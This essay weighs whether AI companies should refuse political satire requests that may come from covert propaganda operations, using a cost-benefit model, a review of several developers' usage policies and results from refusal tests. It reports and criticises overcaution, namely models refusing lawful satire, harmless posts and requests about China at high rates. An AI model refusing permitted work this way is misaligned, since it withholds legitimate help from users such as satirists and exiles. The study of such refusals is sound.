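The rule doesn't settle what counts as a cost. Someone who thinks it is worse to punish the innocent than to let the guilty go, as criminal courts do, can set C higher. Someone else might object to discounting the harm by r, because arms dealers also argue that their customers would have bought elsewhere. On this view, making propaganda for a covert operation is wrong even when refusing would prevent nothing. The rule can include this as an extra cost, K, each time the company serves a covert operator. Refusing then makes sense when p > C / (C + rH + K). K should be large for a company that knows whom it is serving, but a company that can't tell the contractor from the campaigner is much less to blame.

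### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies may not either. Of 1,000,000 requests for political satire, 100 come from covert operations, a base rate of one in 10,000. A detector catches 90 per cent of the covert requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones.

The detector flags 90 covert requests and 9,999 honest ones, so the probability that a flagged sender is covert is 90/10,089, or about 0.9 per cent. If C is 1, H is 100 and r is 0.1, a refusal is justified only when that probability is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, which is about ten times higher. If the company refused every flagged request, it would prevent 900 units of harm and impose 9,999 on honest users.

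Refusing would do slightly more harm than good even if it prevented all the harm from propaganda. With r at 1, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1 per cent, and the company would prevent 9,000 units of harm while still causing 9,999. The arms dealer objection does not easily change this result. With r back at 0.1, K would have to exceed 101, which means the company would have to regard unknowingly drawing one cartoon for a covert operator as worse than wrongly refusing a hundred honest people.

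The answer changes when the detector makes fewer false alarms:

| Honest requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Probability that a flagged sender is covert | Cost to honest users | Harm prevented (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 9,999 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 100 | 900 |

The detector breaks even at a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent, or one wrong refusal per 1,100 honest requests. Catching every covert request instead of 90 per cent of them would make little difference by comparison, because it would add only ten correct refusals.

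A higher base rate would help as much as a better detector. If 10,000 of the million requests were covert, the original detector would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 honest ones, and refusing would be justified. A rate that high might be realistic for a narrow group of requests, such as those about a politician a known campaign is attacking. However, honest requests about that politician would probably be rising too.

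An average false-positive rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose 20,000 of the honest requests come from Chinese exiles like Wen, and the detector relies heavily on language and VPN use. Its false-positive rate could still be 1 per cent if it wrongly flagged half of the exiles' requests and almost no others. C is probably higher for Wen than for most users, so the calculation would understate the damage.

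### How accurate a detector could be

A false-positive rate below 0.09 per cent is very hard to achieve. Quelle and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether each reply in their benchmark passed on the harmful claim, and it agreed with human labels 92.3 per cent of the time. The 7.7 per cent of disagreements include both misses and false alarms, so that figure isn't a false-positive rate. But the judge's task was easier than detecting covert operators would be, because everything it needed was in the text.

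The assistants in the same study also treated some harmless requests as risky. When asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, the GPT-5.6 models complied 95 to 97 per cent of the time and the Claude models 70 to 72 per cent. Some of the shortfall came from unwanted advice rather than outright refusal, but even the smallest shortfall, 3 per cent, is over thirty times the break-even rate in the example.

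It would also be hard to show that a detector was good enough. Even if it raised no false alarms, a company would have to test it on about 30,000 honest requests to be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent. Someone would first have to establish that all 30,000 senders were honest. The share of covert requests that the detector catches is even harder to measure, because the only operators available for testing are those whom a company has already caught.

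A program that distinguished satire from false news could stop an assistant from refusing a joke it had mistaken for a lie, which would benefit satirists. But it would not help identify the contractor's strip as covert propaganda, because that strip is satire too. Even a perfect satire detector would pass both strips, and the probability that either sender was covert would stay at one in 10,000.

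### Adding more signals

An obvious way to improve a detector is to require two signals instead of one. Suppose a second signal is as good as the first, appearing in 90 per cent of covert requests and 1 per cent of honest ones. If the two are independent, 81 covert requests and about 100 honest ones will show both. The probability that a flagged request is covert then rises from 0.9 per cent with one signal to about 45 per cent with both, far above the threshold.

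Two signals are independent here if, among honest users, showing the first does not make the second more likely, and the same is true among covert users. Writing in simplified Chinese and using a VPN are far from independent. If half of the honest users who show the first signal also show the second, about 5,000 honest requests will have both, and a request with both will have only a 1.6 per cent chance of coming from a covert user. If every user who shows the first signal also shows the second, the second adds no information.

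A company that multiplied the two signals together without checking that they were independent would be 45 per cent sure about Wen when it should be 1.6 per cent sure. Adding a third signal from the same family, such as an interest in Chinese politics, would raise its confidence further while adding little information. Signals from different sources are more likely to be independent. For example, few honest users who write in Chinese through a VPN will also have their captions appear on thirty new X accounts within the hour, though that signal comes too late for the assistant to use.

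### One very harmful campaign

The example assumes that every covert request does the same harm, but real operations vary widely in the harm they do. Explosive Media's videos reached tens of millions of people, and the NUS Middle East Institute called them "an unqualified success" for the worldwide attention they gained. A critic could reasonably argue that a company should plan for the rare successful campaign, which might help swing an election or prolong a war, rather than the typical one, which almost nobody sees.

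A larger H changes the answer. With the original detector and r at 0.1, refusing flagged requests becomes worthwhile once the average covert request does more than about 1,111 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. One extreme case can raise the average that far. Suppose 99 of the 100 covert requests do 100 units of harm each and the last does a million. The average is then about 10,100, and the threshold for refusing falls to about 0.1 per cent. The company should refuse all 10,089 flagged requests, even though more than 99 per cent of them are honest. It still shouldn't refuse the whole million, because the probability that an unflagged or unexamined sender is covert is at most 0.01 per cent.

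One reply is that a refusal prevents less of the harm from a very large campaign. The Internet Research Agency had 400 employees, and CopyCop had its own models and support from military intelligence. If so, the company can't multiply the average r by the average harm, because r is lowest for the most harmful campaigns. But this reply isn't enough by itself, because refusing in the example would be worthwhile if it prevented just over 1 per cent of the largest campaign's harm, and it is hard to be confident that it would prevent less than that.

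A campaign of that size is also unlikely to depend on a single cartoon. Spreading its harm over thousands of requests wouldn't reduce the total, but it would give investigators thousands of chances to notice the campaign. If they would have stopped it anyway, refusing the cartoons adds little. This argument is stronger for operators who work mostly inside ChatGPT than for those who only occasionally request a picture there.

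The critic also assumes that only covert requests have extreme cases. Most honest cartoons probably have as little effect as most propaganda, but a few expose a scandal or give people under a dictatorship something to rally around. If such cases raised the average harm of a wrong refusal from 1 to just over 9, refusing the flagged requests would again do more harm than good. Nobody has measured either extreme, so a company that weighs the worst possible propaganda against the average piece of satire is assuming without evidence that it should refuse.

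The known large cases don't clearly show that satire is the danger. Researchers still disagree about what the Internet Research Agency achieved, and Explosive Media may not have changed many minds. DC Weekly's most successful story was a false report about yachts. Recorded Future says CopyCop's targeted material regularly attracts high engagement from real users, but this material is largely deepfakes, forged dossiers, interviews with fake whistleblowers and similar content. People at a Moscow think tank probably prepared it. Recorded Future's earlier research found that CopyCop's bulk AI articles had drawn little or no amplification as of June 2024.

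The large-H objection is therefore much stronger for a request to forge a government document than for one to draw a politician in a blindfold. Few honest people need a convincing forgery, so p is higher and refusing them does less harm in total. A company can be strict about forgeries without being equally strict about satire.

The rule also gives a different result when the company does something less drastic than refuse. Suppose it provides the cartoon for a flagged request but an investigator then looks through the account, and the loss to an honest user is only 0.02 because most never notice. If the investigation prevents the same tenth of the harm, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent, so the original detector's 0.9 per cent is enough. But the company's staff would read the private conversations of 9,999 honest people to find 90 operators.

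## What the AI companies' rules say

AI developers around the world have begun to publish behaviour specifications alongside their usage policies. However, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write a specification. A useful test of either kind of document is whether it would stop the contractor, the campaigner, both or neither.

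### OpenAI's usage policy

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November bans deceit, spam and impersonation. It also bans political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting.

The contractor breaks these rules by posting the strip under a false name. It is less clear whether the campaigner does, because the policy never mentions satire and does not define lobbying. The campaigner wants to influence a council vote, and many people would call that lobbying, particularly if the last panel reads "Tell the council to vote no". OpenAI probably doesn't mean to keep a resident's comic strip out of a Facebook group, but it offers only general assurances that it assumes the best of its users and that they can appeal if it makes a mistake.

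### When a cartoon becomes campaigning

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", in text, sound or pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The advocacy can be direct or implied.

The electricity strip falls outside this definition because a council vote is not a ballot measure. If the data centre's opponents forced a referendum, the strip would become campaign material, and its legitimacy would depend on whether it was "scaled".

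OpenAI gives no number for that. It looks at whether a campaign is building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and planning, to brainstorm slogans, and to draft speeches and talking points that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, robocalls or posts, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to segments of the electorate break the rules even if a human checks each one before it goes out.

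OpenAI's definition is hard to apply to cartoons. It explicitly includes visual material, and nobody delivers a cartoon the way a candidate delivers a speech. One drawing is hardly a workflow, but the banned examples include "posts" with no minimum quantity. Suppose a satirist has ChatGPT draw a hostile cartoon of the same candidate every morning for the month before an election. Thirty such cartoons imply advocacy against the candidate, but the definition doesn't settle whether they are a scaled campaign or an ordinary month's work for a newspaper cartoonist.

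OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This reason for limiting volume applies to honest campaigns as much as to deceptive ones. OpenAI was concerned about volume before ChatGPT. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tools to generate tweets and Instagram posts. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred applications for campaigning and lobbying because it was still working out how effective personalised persuasion might be.

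The same help page also bans fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments, and other "astroturfed activity" (manufactured support that poses as a grassroots movement). This rule fits the objections to false sources and false crowds much better than a limit on volume does. It doesn't prohibit the strip itself, and it applies to everyone, so a local developer who invents thirty supporters breaks it, as does a foreign ministry's contractor who does the same.

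### Targeted persuasion

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root-level rule, which means that neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. The model may still write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as the content doesn't exploit a particular group's characteristics.

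OpenAI illustrates the rule with several requests:

- A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice: the model should write it.
- A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor: the model should decline, and offer a letter that isn't personally targeted.
- Posts to stir anti-government feeling among British 18- to 25-year-olds by emphasising their economic anxieties: the model should decline, and offer posts on personal finance and the economy for a broad audience.

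The original request for the electricity strip doesn't specify an audience, so the model should draw it. If the user instead requested a strip "that will frighten pensioners in Dayton about heating their homes", the model should probably decline and offer a general version. But the campaigner is more likely than the contractor to write that sentence, because pensioners may be the people who turn up at council meetings and the campaigner has no reason to hide who the strip is for. The contractor can leave the pensioners out of the prompt and target them later, when choosing where to post.

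The boundary between a group and a broad audience is also unclear. One request that OpenAI lists as forbidden asks how to turn "Indian voters" against their government. If all of India's voters are a demographic group, then Ohio's voters presumably are too, and a satirist who mentions them would be more restricted than one who doesn't. The Indian example is plausibly forbidden because it asks for a strategy to change a population's minds, while a cartoon only expresses a view. But the rule covers "advice, instructions, or content", so its wording doesn't make that distinction.

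One of OpenAI's examples shows what a model should do when it can't verify who is writing. A user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two who is leaning towards Candidate X, and asks the model to change his mind. Whether or not he is telling the truth, the model should give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

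OpenAI lists targeted political manipulation under "restricted content", but the model may translate, paraphrase or correct restricted content that a user supplies, provided it adds no new restricted content. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from having it transformed. This makes sense for a person who wants to understand a leaked propaganda plan, as Wen might. It is less convincing when someone wants to spread propaganda, because a translation can reach millions of people who could not read the original.

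Political content is also an area where OpenAI's principles differ from public opinion. When OpenAI compared people's rankings of model replies with rankings based on the Spec, the two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Good intentions and unasked questions

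When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the 2025 Spec tells the model to assume good intent and comply. The model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build the bomb, because the formula is in any school textbook and mentioning a bomb isn't evidence that the user wants one. But if the user says the volume will help them buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

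Under these instructions, the model should draw the comic strip for both senders without asking whether either works for a government. Asking would achieve little, since the contractor would lie and the campaigner might resent the question. If the contractor volunteers that the strip is for a network of fake accounts, the model can refuse because of that stated purpose, which doesn't affect honest satirists. ChatGPT refused for this kind of reason when it was asked to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

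OpenAI's usage policies forbid spamming and scamming, but the Spec notes that such violations are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they concern "how content is used after it is generated". OpenAI therefore addresses them mainly at the system level, which in practice means monitoring and account-level enforcement. The contractor's false identity is a violation of this kind, so under the 2025 Spec the model doesn't fail by drawing the strip. Any failure by OpenAI would come later, if it didn't notice the accounts.

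### The version of October 2026

OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec of 29 October 2026 is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new text similar to the old both philosophically and in practice.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI left its "red-line principles" unchanged, including the one behind the rule on political manipulation. In the 2025 text, that principle commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. The chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses and users, is also fundamentally the same.

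The more detailed rules are probably still in place too. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises OpenAI's announcement and does not mention dropping the manipulation rule, the assumption of good intent or the ban on asking about intent. Most of what OpenAI retired was guidance on style. A summary can miss a reworded sentence, though, so the 2025 examples are a better guide to OpenAI's approach than to its current wording.

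Two additions could affect how the assumption of good intent works. The first is the section on memories and past conversations, which could help a satirist whose earlier requests make the joke obvious. It could also count against a user who has just asked for forty complaints in forty invented voices and now wants a cartoon to go with them. The second is that OpenAI's account of minimising harm also includes the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Deception is a foreseeable consequence of supplying a set of fake residents, but a comic strip about electricity bills has many other possible uses.

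Mowshowitz also reports that the model should seek clarification when it needs to, which is compatible with the ban on asking about intent. The model may ask how many panels the user wants, or whether the mayor should be recognisable, because the answer affects the drawing. Asking who employs the user would only help it decide whether to draw the cartoon at all.

The evidence that OpenAI still relies on its investigators is more direct. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes teams that look for patterns of misuse, including covert influence operations. The page's October update repeats that the company's bans on election interference and demobilisation always apply.

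The new Spec doesn't require a cartoon to be fair. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The model approaches questions objectively by default but can take a side when a user asks. Someone who requests a strip about how data centres push up bills is asking it to take a side, so the model doesn't need to add a panel giving the power company's version.

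OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in harder cases that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too easy to teach this, because several considerations point to the same answer. A lawful cartoon from an unknown sender is harder because the considerations conflict. Models can also fail to follow a clear rule. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than on the Spec as a whole.

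### Pictures of real people

OpenAI used to be much stricter about drawing politicians. At the start of 2024, its image generator, DALL·E, had guardrails to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. A rule like that stops the contractor's Trump cartoon and everyone else's, because political caricature depicts real people.

The current usage policy bans using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and gives photorealistic images and voices as examples. A cartoon of Dayton's mayor signing a contract in a blindfold should be allowed, because nobody would take it for a photograph, but a realistic image of the mayor asleep at the signing table might not be. This is roughly the distinction between an obvious fake and a hidden one, and it permits caricature without mentioning it.

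In October 2026 OpenAI added a rule for elections. When someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, the model now produces a cartoonish illustration instead of a realistic picture. OpenAI writes that this "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary". None of these three pages on elections and usage comes closer to mentioning satire. Someone who asks for a picture of officials feeding ballots to a goat gets a drawing that can't pass as evidence, whether they wanted a joke or a hoax.

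The rule is harder on satirists who use photomontage, because their jokes often depend on images that look realistic. It also doesn't cover cartoons with false captions. OpenAI acknowledges this by applying its bans on interference and demobilisation to cartoons as well, because a funny drawing that gives the wrong election date can still stop people voting.

OpenAI separately bans deception about the origin of AI-generated content, and it puts invisible watermarks and other provenance data into the images its tools generate. The contractor's strip would carry the same kind of mark as the campaigner's strip.

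### Exceptions for governments

A rule against covert propaganda should apply to the company's own government as well as to that government's rivals. OpenAI's usage policy bans all use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it. As written, this covers the contractor if the client is an intelligence service, even before anyone creates a false account.

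But OpenAI can exempt chosen partners from "certain restrictions" case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Its example of an approved use is national security work that benefits people and strengthens democratic governance. Approved agencies must keep human judgment over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force, and must still follow OpenAI's limits on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight.

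The usage policy doesn't list covert influence abroad among the things approved partners may never do. This omission isn't evidence that OpenAI has approved any such campaign, and the general ban on deceit may well still apply. But an American agency could describe a secret campaign against a hostile government as strengthening democracy, as defenders of *Parazit* might. Readers can't tell from the policy whether OpenAI would accept that description.

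Anthropic was more explicit when it introduced exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024. Those agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, including identifying covert influence campaigns, but the restrictions on disinformation campaigns and censorship stayed in place. An agency could therefore use Claude to look for campaigns like the contractor's but not to run a disinformation campaign of its own. The word "disinformation" might not cover a covert campaign made up entirely of accurate cartoons, since such a campaign would deceive people only about its source.

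### How Anthropic narrowed its ban

Anthropic's earlier usage policy prohibited promoting or advocating for a particular candidate, party, issue or position. Read literally, this covered the electricity strip, the cartoon about tariffs and most other political cartoons. The rule treated the contractor and the campaigner the same only because it banned both.

Anthropic announced a narrower policy in August 2025, effective from 15 September. It said it had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes, and that it was still concerned about this. But users had told the company that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibit political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns.

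Under the new policy, the campaigner may ask Claude to script the strip and may post it under a pen name that misleads nobody. The contractor breaks the rules by posting a strip as an invented neighbour. This reflects the moral difference between them much better than the old ban did, but Anthropic has to detect the deception after Claude has answered. The company accepted that some deceptive users would get cartoons so that honest users could get them too. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same message, which helps Claude decide how to respond.

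Claude's instructions on creative writing have been stricter than the policy. Anthropic adds standing instructions, called system prompts, to every conversation in its own apps. In those it published during 2025, it told Claude to avoid creative content about real, named public figures and not to put invented quotations from them into persuasive writing. These instructions would not affect the electricity strip, which contains no real person, but a sketch in which Trump explains tariffs to a penguin would conflict with both.

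The ban on invented quotations clearly exists because a made-up remark can easily lose its context online, but parodists have always made up quotations for politicians. The instructions also applied only to Anthropic's own apps. Developers who used Claude through its programming interface did not get them automatically, so the instructions were more likely to stop an ordinary satirist than a firm with technical staff.

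Anthropic also restricts who can be a customer. It does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions. A contractor at a privately owned Chinese technology company would be ineligible whatever the request. The rule would not apply if the same client hired an American firm. Wen can use Claude in Toronto, but a satirist who stayed in Chengdu cannot.

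Companies have to enforce such bans, like any other rule. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either, but the people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" still used it.

### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) bans impersonating people, or making misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A satirist could appeal to the artistic exception, though Google decides whether to grant it. The policy's wording on deception separates the two Ohio senders, but the artistic exception would not, because the contractor's strip is as much a work of art as the campaigner's.

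Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, also focuses on deception. It has banned disinformation, impersonation, fake online engagement and passing off the model's output as human work. CopyCop's use of modified Llama models conflicts with these bans, but Meta cannot stop it by closing an account, because open-weight models can be run without one. The policy has also banned military use and espionage, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

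Meta's published rules on hate speech on Facebook include an exception for satire. In 2021 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of a satirical meme about Turkey and the Armenian genocide, and Meta then added the exception.

xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, has relied on more general rules. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the model's guardrails. On images of real people, it singled out pornographic depictions. A clothed cartoon of Trump, or a strip with no real person in it, would raise no obvious problem under that policy, whoever asked for it.

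The Chinese developer DeepSeek operates under rules that depend much more on content. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit material that incites the subversion of state power or damages the national image. The measures allow a comic strip about American electricity bills but might prohibit one that blamed the Chinese Communist Party for bills in Chengdu, even if an honest resident drew and signed it.

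DeepSeek also publishes models for others to run. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computer can therefore have it write the strip without agreeing to a usage policy.

### What triggers each rule

Satire does not itself trigger any of these rules, and only Google's artistic exception and Meta's rules for Facebook explicitly protect it. The table shows what does trigger them. "Identity" can mean either the customer or the person in the picture. A ban on certain customers does not restrict caricature itself, while a ban on drawing public figures stops everyone from caricaturing them.

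| Rule | Trigger | Effect on the electricity strip |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: campaign messaging | Scale, with content about a candidate, party or ballot measure | None, unless there is a referendum |
| OpenAI: lobbying | Undefined | Unclear for the campaigner |
| OpenAI: fake comments and endorsements | Deception | Bans the contractor's false residents, but not the strip |
| OpenAI: political manipulation (2025 Spec) | Targeting | None, unless the request singles out a group |
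| OpenAI: likeness without consent | Identity of the person shown, with deception | None |
| OpenAI: unapproved intelligence work | Identity and purpose of the customer | Bars the contractor if the client is an intelligence service |
| Anthropic: advocacy ban, before September 2025 | Content | Banned it for both senders |
| Anthropic: political rules since September 2025 | Deception, disruption or targeting | Ban the contractor's use only |
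| Anthropic: creative writing instructions of 2025 | Identity of the person shown | None |
| Anthropic: ownership rule | Identity of the customer | Bars the contractor if its firm is Chinese-owned |
| Google: prohibited use policy of 2024 | Deception, with possible exceptions for art | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, but not the strip |
| Meta: Llama policy | Deception | Bans the contractor's fake engagement |
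| xAI: policy of January 2025 | Mostly illegality and harm | No obvious effect |
| DeepSeek: Chinese rules on public services | Content | None, because it criticises American bills |

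## What models refuse when tested

Researchers send models large batches of political requests and count the refusals. Recent models refuse few ordinary requests. On a May 2026 test of political even-handedness, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reported refusal rates of 1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 7 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 per cent for Grok 4.3. These are averages, and some models refuse far more often when a request concerns a particular country.

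### The same request about three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, published in September 2026 as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight ones (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each model received 228 requests in English, all from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful.

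For 216 of the requests, the researchers took 18 policy topics and wrote 12 versions of each by changing three things:

- Place: two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy, or two invented towns.
- Collective-action potential: the user wants help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, or wants to research and write something alone.
- Slant: the user supports or opposes the government's policy.

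The other 12 requests had no political content, such as organising a charity book drive.

The design tests a theory about censorship. Earlier research on the Chinese internet found that censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people act together. If Chinese models have inherited those priorities, their refusals should depend more on whether the user wants to organise people than on whether the user criticises the government.

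The table shows the percentage of political requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American-developed | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, for instance, gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

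Among the Chinese-developed models, asking for help with organising people raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, and asking for help with opposing the government raised it by 15.0. These models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7 per cent of requests to write criticism of it without organising anyone. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points when the activity was something like a book drive, so organising as such wasn't the main reason for refusal.

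The models refused 41.7 per cent of requests for solitary criticism, which is still high and makes their refusals much less selective than the theory predicts. The models could evidently tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests at all.

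The American models weren't neutral about China either. They refused more than a fifth of requests about it and none about foreign democracies, a group that included American cities. Opposition to the government made no difference when the user wanted to write alone, but it made these models less likely to help with organising.

None of the 228 requests asked for satire. The electricity comic strip is most like the solitary writing tasks, and the American models refused one in 200 of those. If a last panel told everyone in town to come to the council meeting, the strip would be closer to organising.

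### What the experiment can show about cause

The method resembles studies in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. Only the place changes, so something about the place must explain the different refusal rates. A model's general caution can't explain them, because the same model received every version. The mere mention of a place can't explain them either, because the Chinese models responded to invented towns much as they did to foreign ones.

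One weakness is that the same words can be a different request in another country. The 18 topics include redistricting and campaign finance, which mean something quite different in a Chinese city, if they mean anything there. A petition that is routine in Toronto may be dangerous in Chongqing, even if the user describes it as lawful, so some refusals may reflect a realistic risk to the user's safety.

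The experiment also can't show why the models treat China differently. Chinese law could have led developers to train their models this way. The models could also have learned the pattern from text the state had already censored, or overgeneralised from training against other harms. The American models' refusals about China suggest that legal pressure on the developer isn't the only cause.

*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes separate evidence that training data matters, from a study published in *Nature* in May. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

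Liu and colleagues have much weaker evidence that Chinese models are unusually reluctant about politics in general. They compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large. The difference vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

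### Limericks about leaders

There is little direct evidence about satire. The most relevant test is in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board asked ten models to write limericks satirising leaders and institutions in ten places, and protest flyers criticising them. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States don't. The researchers wrote their prompts in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters.

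The researchers counted a limerick as a refusal if it praised its target or mentioned no fault, which is a sensible rule for satire. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent about the permissive ones. These figures combine limericks and flyers. The models generally refused flyers more often, so the rates for limericks alone were lower.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about permissive places and 30 per cent of those about restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 and 59 per cent respectively, and GPT-5.2 refused 23 and 24 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 accounted for about two-fifths of all refusals about permissive places, so hardly any of the ten models had a rate close to the 14 per cent average.

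Some of these figures are uncertain because a table in the Oversight Board's study contradicts its text. Swapping the table's Gemini and DeepSeek rows, and swapping its two GPT rows, would make it match the text, so the rows are probably mislabelled. The text is more likely to be right because it quotes a refusal about China from DeepSeek-R1, which refused nothing according to the table.

Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. This counts against the idea that refusals follow speech laws. The dispute over Taiwan's status may influence these models' refusals more than Taiwanese law does.

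The Board concludes that people in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer for a demonstration against events in China. That may be true, but the prompt placed the protest in the country concerned, where a flyer can get someone arrested. The limericks are better evidence because a joke about Xi Jinping doesn't imply that anyone is protesting in China. It would be useful to know how large the gap was for limericks alone.

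The researchers also asked for satirical limericks "depicting or endorsing violence" against leaders, and for arguments that such violence was justified. Models refused more than 90 per cent of these requests whatever the country, although Grok 4 Fast wrote the violent limerick 35 per cent of the time. The prompt doesn't distinguish between depicting violence and endorsing it, but satirists often depict violence they don't endorse. For example, few viewers would have taken the Iranian embassy's picture of Jesus punching Trump as a call to hit him.

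### Parties, pictures and headlines

The Board compared countries, so its test doesn't show whether a model will mock one party's leader but refuse to mock another's. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) offers a small hint that this can happen. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, declined to estimate how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris but gave an estimate for Donald Trump. However, estimating a poll result differs a lot from writing a joke, and the model is very old.

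The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested chatbots several times on controversial but lawful speech. Its first audit, in February 2024, covered six systems. Most of them refused more than 40 per cent of the prompts, and some would argue one side of a question but not the other, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The extract calls the evidence of one-sidedness anecdotal. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that some models had become more open by April 2025. The think tank tested eight chatbots in another round that October, according to its *New Report* (2025).

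Image generators were more restrictive for a time. Before the 2024 American election, Midjourney blocked all pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its chief executive, David Holz, said he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech, Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Weeks earlier, campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had got popular image generators to produce election disinformation in 41 per cent of attempts.

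That group counted every picture it obtained as a failure, whereas The Future of Free Speech worried about every refusal. Both were reasonable, because they asked for different things. But a company could not satisfy both by raising or lowering its overall refusal rate.

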